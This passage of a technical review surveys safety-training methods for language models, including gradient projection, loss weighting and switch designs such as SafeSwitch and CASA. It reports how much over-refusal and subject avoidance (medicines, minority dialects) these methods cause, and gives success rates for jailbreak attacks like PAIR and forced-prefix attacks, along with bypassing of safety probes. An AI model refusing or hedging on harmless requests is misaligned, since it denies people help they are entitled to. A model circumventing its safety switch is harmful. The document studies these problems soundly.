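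| Llama fine-tuned on | Harmful replies after ordinary training | Harmful replies with projection | Task score, ordinary | Task score, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% | 1.9% | – | – |
| Maths | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Code | 28.5% | 0.0% | 98.3 | 98.0 |

The original model gave harmful replies to 1.5% of the same requests, so it was safer after training on maths or code than before. In Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 23.6% to 1.8% after training on maths. This is odd because the method only removes parts of the task gradient and never adds the safety gradient to the update. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the steps in which the two gradients agree. Another possibility is that the model now refuses more requests of every kind, but their evaluation doesn't test for over-refusal.

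Yi and colleagues also project the task gradient, using the formula from the example, and then add the safety gradient to the update. Their safety loss keeps the model's probabilities close to those of the original model on 100 harmful prompts. They averaged results over five datasets in which 5% to 25% of the examples were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, 49.4% of replies were harmful and accuracy on film reviews was 94.3%. Their method, SafeGrad, lowered these figures to 4.0% and 93.7%. Mixing 100 safety examples into the customer's data left 22.8% of replies harmful.

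It is hard to tell how much of SafeGrad's advantage comes from projection. When safety examples are mixed into 1,000 customer examples, they make up about one in eleven of the total, whereas SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at every step and gives it the same weight as the customer's batch. Projection may have little effect by comparison. If the two gradients are equally long, projection at a cosine of −0.05 raises the weight of the safety loss only from 1 to 1.05. The type of safety loss also matters. With 20% harmful data, 4.4% of replies were harmful under SafeGrad, compared with 11.7% when it used an ordinary refusal loss. Adding the two gradients without projection, using the same batches and the same loss, would show what projection adds, but the main experiments don't include this comparison.

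### Projecting the safety gradient to protect general ability

A developer who worries that safety labels will damage the text needs the opposite priority. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, project the safety gradient. They take small sets of general examples, compute a reference gradient for each set, and turn these gradients into directions u₁, u₂ and so on that are orthogonal to one another and have length one. The update then follows

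g_safe′ = g_safe − Σ (g_safe · u_j) u_j.

They apply this correction at every step, even when the gradients agree. If g_safe in the earlier example were (1, 1), its dot product with g_gen would be 3, and a step on the safety loss would also improve generation. A rule that corrects only conflicting gradients would leave g_safe unchanged. Sun and colleagues' rule reduces it to (−0.2, 0.4), less than a third of its length, and discards the shared improvement, which is a loss for anyone who wants joint training because the tasks might help each other.

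The safety training uses preference pairs to teach the model to favour a safe reply over an unsafe one. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 10,000 safety examples mixed with 10,000 general examples, instead of with gradient projection.

| Test (higher is better) | Before | Safety training | With projection | With general examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (harmful requests) | 56.59 | 97.66 | 85.89 | 57.28 |
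| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.28 | 41.22 | 63.77 | 64.51 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.90 | 0.25 | 3.05 | 2.59 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.07 | 66.21 | 71.57 | 71.36 |

Safety training lowered the model's instruction-following score by 26 points, and projection recovered all but 3.5 of them. But projection also removed about 12 of the 41 points the model had gained on harmful requests. Mixing in general examples protected the other abilities equally well but eliminated nearly all the safety gain, although a smaller share of general examples might have balanced the two better. The trade-off varies by model. In Qwen2.5-7B, projection raised the StrongReject score from 63.60 to 72.64 and left instruction-following about the same.

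The projection protects only what the reference examples cover. With examples about truthfulness alone, Qwen's SimpleQA score rose from 1.57 to 3.17, but its scores for following instructions fell. With examples about helpfulness alone, its SimpleQA score reached only 1.94. Using both kinds of examples raised it to 3.35 and gave the best overall balance.

If the generation data contains little about medicines, its gradient will barely reflect changes in how the model writes about them, so projection will not stop the model from learning to avoid the subject. A developer could try to prevent this by building one of the reference directions from good answers to harmless questions about medicines, drugs and chemistry. But, as with extra borderline labels, someone would have to think of the subjects in advance.

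The reference directions also go out of date as the weights change. Sun and colleagues obtained the SimpleQA score of 3.35 by recomputing them every five steps. When they computed the directions only once, the score was 1.50, no better than without projection.

### Leaving the priority to chance

When the gradients conflict, Gao and colleagues' program picks one at random to project and leaves the other unchanged, so neither has fixed priority. Their safety loss trains the model to refuse harmful requests both normally and when the neurons most associated with such requests are switched off. Their test of projection is the most direct because they compared it with a plain sum of the same losses. The results below are for Llama fine-tuned on film reviews. PAIR is an attack that rewrites the prompt, and NeuroStrike switches off neurons involved in refusal.

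| Update | Task accuracy | Harmful replies under PAIR | Harmful replies under NeuroStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Both gradients projected | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| One gradient projected at random | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Accuracy without safety training was 0.93, so random projection barely reduced it, while the plain sum left it not far above chance on a task with two possible answers.

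A difference this large is hard to explain, because all three updates are weighted sums of the same two gradients. If the gradients are equally long, projecting both lengthens the plain sum without changing its direction. Accuracy also stayed between 0.89 and 0.93 when Gao and colleagues kept the projection but set the weight of the safety loss to 0.5, 1 or 2. They averaged over ten training runs, so chance is unlikely to be the cause, but they don't report a search for the best weights under the plain sum. I would want to see the result repeated before relying on it.

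### Loss weights, late starts and alternating phases

Simpler methods leave the gradients alone and change the strength or timing of the safety loss. The simplest is to adjust the loss weight λ. In the two-weight example, a small descent step using g_gen + λ g_safe changes the generation loss by −(5 − λ) and the safety loss by −(2λ − 1), in multiples of the step size, so both losses fall for any λ between 0.5 and 5. With two tasks, some range of weights lowers both losses unless the gradients are exactly opposite, so *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* overstates the problem when it calls weighting methods powerless once gradients are more than 90 degrees apart.

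The acceptable range of λ, however, changes with the task. Zhang and colleagues varied the balance between a refusal loss and four tasks. A fairly wide range of weights worked for code but only a narrow one for maths, and some of the acceptable ranges barely overlapped. A λ that suits a model's current training data may therefore be wrong after the data changes.

A late start, such as SafeKey's delay until 60% of training, limits the number of steps in which the losses can conflict, but it doesn't prevent conflict in the remaining steps.

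Alternating training uses one loss for a while and then the other, as DIRECTOR does with its batches. If the steps are small, one step on each loss moves the weights almost exactly as a single step on their sum would, so alternating doesn't remove a conflict. The Lisa method adds a penalty that keeps the weights from moving far between phases. In Yi and colleagues' tests, Lisa gave more harmful replies than simple mixing on film reviews (32.8% against 22.8%) but fewer on maths (8.2% against 20.9%). Zhang and colleagues also found it better than mixing on a combination of maths and harmful examples (12.6% against 29.4%). The best schedule seems to depend on the task.

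### Whether projection beats a tuned sum

Researchers in multi-task learning have argued about this for several years, mostly without safety in mind. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes that weighting every task's loss equally can leave some tasks with poor results, so many methods adjust the loss weights or the gradients during training. One of the best known is PCGrad, from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* by Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020). When two tasks' gradients conflict, PCGrad uses projection to remove the part of each that opposes the other.

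Two critiques followed in 2022. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) summarises and tests both. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues argued that the specialised methods work mainly as regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. When they added standard regularisation to a plain sum, it performed about as well with less computation. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons had tuned the plain sum badly. By trying many fixed weights, they could trace a curve of trade-offs between tasks, while a specialised method gave only one point on it.

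Gama and Grassi partly disagree. They tested 16 methods on simple images, then tried the most promising ones on harder problems. They scored each method by its average percentage change compared with training a separate network for each task.

| Problem | Equal weights | Well-chosen fixed weights | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks on handwritten digits | −8.95 | −3.25 | −2.14 |
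| Three tasks on street scenes | −5.31 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7 | −53.66 | −53.62 |

The specialised methods clearly beat equal weights, but good fixed weights came close to them on every problem. PCGrad scored −8.20 on the digits, barely better than equal weights. The digit problem is the closest to a two-headed language model because its two tasks, classifying one digit and redrawing the other, use different kinds of loss.

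Gama and Grassi took their fixed weights from a run of a specialised method, so finding them took extra compute. On the molecules, one set of weights gave results from about −50 to −95. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large studies in favour of weighted sums but likewise describes finding the weights efficiently as an open problem. It also notes that a weighted sum can't reach trade-offs on non-convex parts of the trade-off curve. *AHA* (2025) defends fixed weights as stable, computationally efficient and already standard in large-scale training.

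The search is much easier with only two losses, because a model with one LM head and one safety head has a single λ to tune. Trying five or six values is practical, at least on a small model. Gama and Grassi tested no language tasks and treated all tasks as equally important, so their results don't settle the question for language models. A tuned λ is still the right comparison for any projection method, and the safety studies rarely include one.

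Gama and Grassi also suggest predicting when specialised methods help from the average cosine between each task's gradient and the mean of all the gradients. Equal weights did well when this average was around 0.7 and badly when it was around 0.45 or 0.3. But part of this pattern comes from the number of tasks. Gradients of equal length at right angles to one another don't conflict, yet their average is 0.71 with two tasks, 0.58 with three and 0.30 with eleven. For two gradients of equal length whose cosine with each other is −0.16, the most negative value from Yi and colleagues, the average would be 0.65. If a safety head produced conflicts of that size, a plain sum might handle them reasonably well.

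### What the guarantee leaves out

Projection keeps a loss constant only to first order, that is, for steps so small that the gradient doesn't change along the way. Real steps are larger, and the remaining error can add up over thousands of them, a limit Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the safety loss can drift, but their proof assumes the update is fully orthogonal to the safety gradient, and removing ten directions that hold 85% of that gradient's squared length doesn't guarantee this.

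When the trunk has already learned its generation data well, the average generation gradient is close to zero, and the gradient from any one batch mostly reflects the peculiarities of that batch. Projecting the safety gradient against that batch's gradient therefore protects generation on those few texts and not much else.

The optimiser can also undo the correction. Zhang and colleagues and Yi and colleagues both trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. On the first step, this turns every entry into roughly 1 or −1. In the two-weight example, the corrected safety gradient (−0.6, 1.2) becomes (−1, 1), which is the original safety gradient and conflicts with g_gen as before. The plain sum (1, 2) and the projected version (1.4, 2.2) both become (1, 1), so projection makes no difference to the combined update on that step.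 Later steps are less extreme because AdamW averages over past gradients, but orthogonality is still not guaranteed, and Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes an optimiser without this rescaling. A developer could project the update after AdamW has rescaled it, but this would make the training program more complicated.

Projection also needs more computation than a plain sum, which takes one backward pass through the trunk, because it computes a separate gradient for each loss and must hold both in memory. Zhang and colleagues' training time rose by 28%, from 1.26 to 1.61 GPU hours. Sun and colleagues' rose from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though mixing in general examples took over four hours. SafeGrad roughly doubled the product of memory and time with an ordinary refusal loss, and nearly quadrupled it with the loss that needs a copy of the original model.

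Projecting at the hidden state h, before the two gradients enter the trunk, would take less computation. But gradients that are at right angles at h can still produce conflicting changes in the weights, because the matrix K, which describes how texts share weights, can turn one towards the other. Measuring the conflict takes far less computation than correcting it. A developer could compute the cosine between the two gradients on the trunk's weights every hundred steps, separately for ordinary text and for harmless text on sensitive subjects, and add projection only if the conflict persists after tuning λ.

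## The case for a switch between the safety verdict and the generator

Supporters of a switch want the safety verdict to change the text, but only through one explicit variable that an operator can read, record and set by hand. The model should refuse or answer differently when the switch is on, and otherwise write as it would have without the added safety training. Projection and a well-chosen loss weight, by contrast, aim to keep safety training from changing the text by accident. DIRECTOR, like a switch, lets a safety score act on the text, but it reweights every candidate token in every reply, so it affects harmless replies too.

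Whether harmless replies really stay the same depends on which weights the developers trained to build the switch.

### Switches that leave the original weights alone

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, froze a chat model and trained two probes and a second LM head to go with it. One probe estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other the probability that the model will comply. The program multiplies them:

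p(unsafe) = p(harmful) × p(comply).

Suppose the harm probe gives a request for malware a score of 0.9. If the compliance probe gives 0.8, the product of the two scores is 0.72 and the program intervenes. If the model is about to refuse and the compliance probe gives 0.1, the product is 0.09 and the program does nothing. The harm probe reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The compliance probe runs only after the model has written three tokens, because compliance is easier to predict once the reply has begun.

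If the product exceeds 0.5, the program replaces the LM head with the second one, the refusal head, which Han and colleagues trained on refusals with explanations written by GPT-4o. The trunk stays the same, so the program can reuse the hidden states it has already computed.

*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a switch for models that read images as well as text. The switch can turn on and off during a reply. Before each token, a linear recogniser scores the last hidden state. If the score exceeds 0.8, the program turns on a LoRA adapter in the middle five layers for the next eight tokens, and another high score restarts the count. The score comes from the same pass that produces the current token's logits, so the adapter can affect only later tokens.

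To train SafeRI, Ma and colleagues cut harmful replies just before the first clearly risky token and added a short transition, such as "I should stop here", followed by a safe continuation. They trained the recogniser to detect the cut-off point, then froze it and trained the adapter to write the new ending.

In both systems, the safety training does not change the weights used to generate ordinary replies. Both groups always picked the most probable token in their tests, so a reply should match the original model's word for word if the switch stays off throughout.

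Han and colleagues compared SafeSwitch with the same refusal head left on for every request. All figures are percentages. Alpaca-eval is the share of open-ended tasks on which a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's.

| | Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) | Alpaca-eval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | |
| Original | 58.11 | 73.50 | 32.58 | 68.10 |
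| Refusal head always on | 2.33 | 36.50 | 17.17 | 66.90 |
| SafeSwitch | 6.56 | 62.50 | 30.60 | 68.05 |
| **Ministral-8B** | | | | |
| Original | 80.89 | 79.00 | 37.69 | 58.40 |
| Refusal head always on | 0.78 | 2.00 | 3.55 | 25.05 |
| SafeSwitch | 7.56 | 55.50 | 32.17 | 58.40 |

The switch keeps most of the safety gain and loses much less general ability than a refusal head that is always on. But this comparison exaggerates the switch's advantage, because the refusal head learned only from refusals and was never meant to answer ordinary questions. A jointly trained model also learns from ordinary text, so it should lose much less ability than the always-on head. The safety figures may also be too optimistic, since the probes and the refusal head both learned from SORRY-Bench requests. When the refusal head learned only from another set, TrustLLM, Llama answered 29.56% of the harmful SORRY-Bench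 requests instead of 6.56%.

SafeRI's gains are smaller, partly because its base models were already fairly safe. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average over five safety tests rose from 86.56 to 88.88, while the average over three general tests barely changed (67.85 to 67.64). With the adapter always on, the safety average was 89.41, but the general average fell to 60.44. The XSTest score, which here counts both correct answers and correct refusals, stayed at 90.50 with the switch and fell to 81.33 without it. On Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, the XSTest score fell from 89.56 to 85.50 even with the switch. SafeRI gave almost no protection against PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack. On Qwen3.5-9B, the attack success rate after ten attempts fell only from 25.31% to 24.06%.

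The gate appears to open fairly often on harmless requests. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, SafeRI raised the score of Qwen3.5-2B from 64.36 to 73.37. A closed gate can't change an answer, so unless the two test runs differed in some other way, the gate must have opened on at least 9% of these questions.

### Switches that retrain the generator

Feng and colleagues put their switch, the safety bit, in the middle of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. An encoder reads the hidden states from the lower half of the layers and lets every position in the prompt use information from every other. A linear layer then outputs several numbers. The sign of the first sets the safety bit s, which is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The others give probabilities for further bits, u, which they describe as a separate code for content. An added attention block passes a vector built from s and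 u to the upper layers.

They first trained the classifier on 18,000 safe and 18,000 unsafe prompts, with a second loss term that pushed the probabilities of the other bits towards one half. They then trained the refusals, using the attention block and LoRA adapters in the upper layers. They paired each of 9,000 prompts with both a helpful answer, with s set to 1, and a refusal, with s set to 0, so only s indicated which reply was correct.

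Calling u a content code is misleading. When the model generates text, the program draws u at random, independently of the prompt, so u carries no information about what the user asked. The upper layers have to get that information from the hidden states. In the paper's own test with ten random draws, the model gave nine different answers to a request for health tips but always the same answer about the capital of France. So u varies the wording, and s is the only part of the code that carries a judgement about the prompt.

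The safety bit cut the average attack success rate from 24.13% to about 2% across three sets of harmful questions and four ways of asking them. It did much worse on one combination, adversarial questions with an appended suffix, where about 20% of attacks succeeded. Ordinary fine-tuning on the helpful answers held the rate for that combination to 5.8%.

The second stage also weakened the generator on the path for safe requests, although the model still answered about as many of them. With the bit set to 1 by hand, it answered 95.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 94.8% for the original model. But its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 36.1% to 24.0%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 46.2% to 41.7%. Fine-tuning the same model on the helpful answers alone left these scores at 33.6% and 45.6%, so most of the loss probably comes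 from the added block and the paired training.

CASA, introduced by Kumar, Peri and colleagues (2026) in *Robust Multimodal Safety via Conditional Decoding*, changes the generator even more directly. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes text, images and sound, to write a safety token before each reply. The reply then depends on that token as it would on any earlier word. A small attention module compares the prompt's hidden states with those of a fixed sentence describing a malicious query and outputs a number v. During training, v scales the logit of the "unsafe" token and 1 − v scales that of the "safe" token. At run time, the program replaces the two logits with v and 1 − v and rules out every other token, so "unsafe" is the more likely verdict whenever v exceeds one half.

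CASA is a form of joint training with a switch added. A stop-gradient keeps its attention module from training the hidden states it reads, but the model also learns to predict the safety token through its LM head, and that loss trains LoRA adapters in the language model itself. The same adapters are also trained on 6,200 refusals and 10,000 ordinary answers, and they stay on for every reply.

In the 3B model, CASA reduced the success rate of attacks from 36.8% to 4.6% on JailbreakV-28k, a set of image attacks, and from 81.3% to 2.3% when the attacker spelled out the harmful word in audio. Without the attention module, the audio attack still succeeded 61.9% of the time. CASA also stopped every attack that forced the reply to begin with words of agreement. Ordinary safety fine-tuning let through 66.5% of these attacks when the forced opening was twelve tokens long.

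Replies to harmless requests also changed, apparently for the better. Human raters found CASA's answers clearer than the original model's in 64.3% of comparisons and less clear in 17.7%. The 3B model's perception score on MME, a test of image understanding, rose from 1,097 to 1,621. Ordinary safety fine-tuning on the same questions also raised the score, to 1,435, so the 10,000 ordinary answers probably explain much of the gain. Kumar and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, where avoidance would be most likely.

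| Design | What sets the switch | What the switch controls | Weights that write a reply judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSwitch | Two probes | Which LM head the program uses | Original |
| SafeRI | A recogniser, before every token | An adapter, for eight tokens at a time | Original |
| Safety bit | An encoder that reads the prompt | A code that the upper layers read | Original lower layers, retrained upper layers |
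| CASA | An attention module that reads the prompt | The first token of the reply | Retrained with adapters |

### Where the false alarms fall

The safety bit lets a developer tell whether a refusal comes from the verdict or from the generator. When the encoder set the bit, the model answered only 32.8% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 95.2% when Feng and colleagues set it to 1 by hand. The verdict therefore accounts for nearly all of the needless refusals, including the refusal to answer a question about how to kill a Python process. With the bit set by hand, however, the model refused only 39.0% of the unsafe prompts, slightly fewer than the original model, so the protection is lost. An attacker who can set the bit gains just as much as one who bypasses or removes the probe in SafeSwitch, which Feng and colleagues criticise for that vulnerability.

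The encoder separated safe and unsafe prompts almost perfectly on its own test data. Its safe examples were everyday instructions, and its unsafe ones came from a collection of prompts that had led models to give harmful replies. The two sets overlapped so little that a word such as "kill" was enough to decide the label. CASA's training data has a similar split, so CASA could have the same weakness.

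Han and colleagues tried to prevent this by having GPT-4o write a harmless version of each harmful request, with the same sentence structure. In one pair, a request for household cleaners that could poison a neighbour's dog became a request for desserts to serve at a party. This stops the probe from relying on sentence structure, but it probably makes dangerous words an even better clue, because the harmless version drops them. The false alarms they list fit this explanation. SafeSwitch flagged questions about how to kill a mosquito, how to bomb the enemy base in a video game, and how Black people suffered discrimination under the Jim Crow laws.

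Averaged over four models, the false-alarm rate was 1.06% on TriviaQA, 9.66% on Alpaca-eval and 21.38% on XSTest. A low average rate in ordinary use can therefore hide a high rate on sensitive subjects. False alarms can also cluster by format. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a detector flagged every harmless prompt written in the same jailbreak template as the harmful ones. Retraining it on harmless prompts in that template removed the problem.

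Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing another. An earlier version of the SafeSwitch paper, *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025), suggests that operators adjust the threshold to make the model more or less conservative. But in *Before the Last Token* (2026), probes of the SafeSwitch type missed many harmful requests inside jailbreak templates and also flagged harmless XSTest prompts. A lower threshold would catch more of those harmful requests but flag more harmless prompts. Better probes or better training data could reduce both errors.

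### Concentrated and diffuse costs

A switch that leaves the original weights alone concentrates its cost in the replies it flags by mistake. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a million harmless requests produce 10,000 altered replies and 990,000 unchanged ones. A change to the trunk may alter all million slightly. Let f be the false-alarm rate, C the average loss when the switch alters a harmless reply, and c the average loss per reply from the trunk change. The switch does less damage in total if

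fC < c.

If a false alarm makes an answer useless, a 1% false-alarm rate lowers average usefulness as much as a change to the trunk that makes every answer 1% less useful.

SafeSwitch's results fit the idea that a false alarm usually spoils an answer and the other answers stay the same. Averaged over the four models, its Alpaca-eval score fell from 34.2 to 31.2, a relative decline of about 9%, and the share of XSTest prompts answered fell from 74.3% to 58.4%, a decline of about 21%. Both relative declines are close to the false-alarm rates on those tests.

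The average false-alarm rate is a poor measure of whether the model avoids particular subjects. Suppose that 20,000 of the million requests are harmless questions about medicines, and that half of the 10,000 false alarms fall on them. The model then refuses a quarter of these questions but only about 0.5% of other harmless requests, so in effect it avoids the subject of medicines. A change to the trunk may also affect some subjects more than others, so neither design guarantees fair treatment of sensitive subjects.

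As with an isolated guard, an operator can find these errors by checking the flagged replies. The program can then undo an error by generating the reply again with the switch off. This recovers the answer the original model would have given if the system uses SafeSwitch or SafeRI, but with the safety bit, the new answer still comes from the retrained generator.

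## Whether shared training makes models avoid subjects

No published study appears to have isolated the gradient of a labelling head and then measured whether the model avoids subjects. It is plausible that joint training causes avoidance, because the algebra gives a mechanism, but it is unproven. Good evidence shows that other safety methods, such as filtering the training data, steering the model at run time, or training on refusals, cause avoidance. That evidence can't settle whether a labelling head does the same, but it provides ways to measure avoidance and several examples of averages that hide it.

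### Four forms of conservative bias

Conservative bias can take four forms, and a model can have one without the others.

| Form | Metric |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | Share of harmless prompts refused, by subject |
| Generic replies | Share of harmless prompts that get a hedged, partial or evasive answer |
| Lower probability for text about or by a group | Rise in loss on that text, compared with the rise on other text |
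| Narrower range of topics | Effective number of topics across repeated samples |

A refusal rate on harmless prompts means little without the rate on risky ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses Youden's J, the share of the riskiest prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. A model that refuses 90% of the riskiest prompts and 10% of the harmless ones has a J of 0.8, while a model that refuses 90% of both has a J of 0.

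Generic replies are harder to count, because a person or another model has to read them. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) call partial refusals and overly cautious answers "pseudo-compliance". Their automatic judge agreed well with human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Weidener and colleagues sort replies into five levels: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (answering a different or narrower question), direct refusal, and no usable reply.

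Some text is harder for any model to predict, so bias in how a model handles text by or about a group should be measured against a control model on the same documents. Suppose safety training raises the per-token loss on tweets in one dialect from 5.5 to 5.9, and on other tweets from 4.8 to 4.9. The measure of bias is the difference between the two increases, which is 0.3 per token.

To measure the range of topics, one can sample many replies to the same open prompt, sort them by topic, and compute

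effective number of topics = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of replies on topic i. Ten equally common topics give 10. If one topic takes 91% of the replies and nine others take 1% each, the result is about 1.6. The Vendi Score applies the same idea to similarities between replies, so it needs no list of topics. It is 1 if all the replies mean the same thing and equals the number of replies if they are all unrelated.

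### Detoxified models and minority groups

The clearest evidence of lost coverage comes from 2021, when two groups tested ways to make language models write less toxic text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on web text after removing documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier. Their strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. With that filter, the chance that a non-toxic prompt would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 0.44 to 0.17.

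The filtered models became worse at predicting every kind of text tested, but the loss rose most for text about or by marginalised groups. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412). After filtering, it predicted the sentences about female actors less well than those about male actors. Before filtering, it also predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but the loss then rose more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about any other ethnic group tested. Filtering widened existing gaps too. The loss on tweets in African-American English, which was already high, rose more than the loss on tweets in White-aligned English.

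Here, biased labels damaged the model by influencing which data it was trained on. No safety gradient reached the model. Human ratings of grammar, clarity and consistency differed from the standard model's by at most 4%, so these tests of general quality did not detect the damage.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) compares four methods of making GPT-2 Medium less toxic. One fine-tunes the model on comments labelled non-toxic. The other three act at run time: PPLM, which shifts the hidden state using a classifier's gradient; GeDi, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a second, smaller model; and a filter that picks the least toxic of ten replies. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities.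 The classifier was trained on online comments rather than tweets, which probably accounts for part of both increases but doesn't explain why one is twice as large as the other.

Stronger detoxification made the bias worse. The model's perplexity on African-American English was about three times its perplexity on White-aligned English without GeDi, and about 400 times at GeDi's strongest setting. Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare continuations of 100 half-finished tweets. When the tweet was in African-American English, all the detoxified models were more likely than plain GPT-2 to change the topic. At least the run-time methods produced this avoidance in the generated text without changing the model's weights.

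Later work suggests that the problem has moved into preference training. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), Mire and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models penalise African-American English. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) reports that models still portray members of a group, especially a minoritised group, as too similar, and that adjusting the sampling settings doesn't fix this. Both papers review other people's experiments, so they are better evidence for the general pattern than for the size of any effect.

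### How a labelling error reaches the text

Xu and colleagues trace these failures to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments target minorities, so the names of those groups occur unusually often in texts labelled toxic. A classifier can then learn to treat the name itself as a sign of toxicity. In Welbl and colleagues' most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". Human raters judged most of the detoxified models' highest-scoring texts harmless.

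Medical, legal and historical vocabulary can mislead a classifier in the same way. Suppose a labelled set has 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe texts, and the word "overdose" occurs in 90 of the unsafe ones and 10 of the safe ones. A classifier that relies on the word will give texts containing it a score of 0.9. If nearly everyone who uses the word with a chatbot is a patient, a parent or a nurse, nearly all the texts it flags for that word will be safe. "Murder" can have the same effect on questions from law students, and "genocide" on questions from history students.

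Errors of this kind are still common. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small safety classifiers of 400 million weights on about 29,000 prompts with human labels. The trained classifiers flagged between 27% and 66% of 15,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. An ordinary chat model with eight billion weights, given only instructions, flagged 2% to 3%. The trained classifiers were also no better at detecting toxic prompts, catching 72% to 93% of a separate set while the chat model caught 93% to 95%. But they scored about as well as the chat model or better on test prompts from the same source as their training data, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. Because the classifiers don't generate replies, the experiment shows how large the labelling error can be but not how it affects generated text.

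How such an error enters the text depends on the route:

- If a developer filters the training data, the harmless documents disappear and the model has fewer examples to learn from.
- If the classifier acts at run time, it lowers the probability of the wrongly flagged words. Take DIRECTOR's rule with γ = 5 and two candidate words that the LM head considers equally likely. If the classifier gives one a 0.99 chance of being safe and the other, an identity term, only 0.6, the identity term's probability falls from 50% to under 8%.
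- If a reward model has the bias, preference training favours replies that leave the subject out.
- If the safety head trains the trunk, the effect depends on whether the training label or only the head's score is wrong.

A wrong "unsafe" label on a harmless question about an overdose would probably make a chat model refuse or hedge more, while a base model might use dangerous words more often. If the label is correct but the head's score is too high, the model may use fewer of the sensitive words a good answer needs, as in the three-word example. Either change can spread to similar questions that have no label.

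A head that scores each candidate word, like DIRECTOR's, passes annotators' errors on to the generated text more directly. If annotators label a harmless tweet in African-American English "toxic", the model could become less likely to write the words of that dialect.

### Needless refusals and hedged answers

Kim and Kim show that the wording of refusal data alone can produce or prevent much of this avoidance. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful ones, and changed only the replies to the harmful requests. Some replies began with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", some only explained why the request was harmful, and some did both. The table gives the share of harmless XSTest requests and harmful AdvBench requests that each model answered.

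| Replies to harmful requests in training | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Mistral-7B, harmless | Mistral-7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 39% | 2% | 49% | 1% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 56% | 5% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 75% | 4% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4% | 83% | 6% |

The model trained on stock refusals with reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The one trained on reasons alone gave instructions for the balloon and still warned against blowing up a house. Kim and Kim attribute the balloon refusal to the fixed opening phrase, which they say teaches the model to connect refusal with surface features of the prompt. On a second set of harmful requests, the models trained on reasons alone were slightly less safe, answering 6% of the requests compared with 2% or less for the others.

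The avoidance came from refusal data, through the generation loss. No safety head was involved, so the result is not direct evidence about whether one interferes with generation. It does show how much avoidance a developer could wrongly blame on a safety head if the training data also contained stock refusals. General tests reveal little of this avoidance. Across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the Llama model that answered only 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts averaged 54.1, and the one that answered 71% averaged 53.3.

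Refusal rates from different papers are hard to compare because the models and training data differ. Kim and Kim also count a hedged answer as a failure, which raises their figures. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained on a fixed refusal refused only 9.2% of the safe XSTest prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones.

A model can also have a low overall refusal rate on ordinary traffic and still avoid particular subjects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests Beam, an open-weight model, on 100,000 real prompts from the WildChat collection. Beam refused 2.3% of them and fully answered 94.7%, much like two comparable models. In a separate test, however, it was less likely to answer harmless requests on subjects related to harm. The report cites the WildChat result as evidence that this caution doesn't extend to ordinary requests, which is reasonable, but the caution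 still affects people who ask about those subjects.

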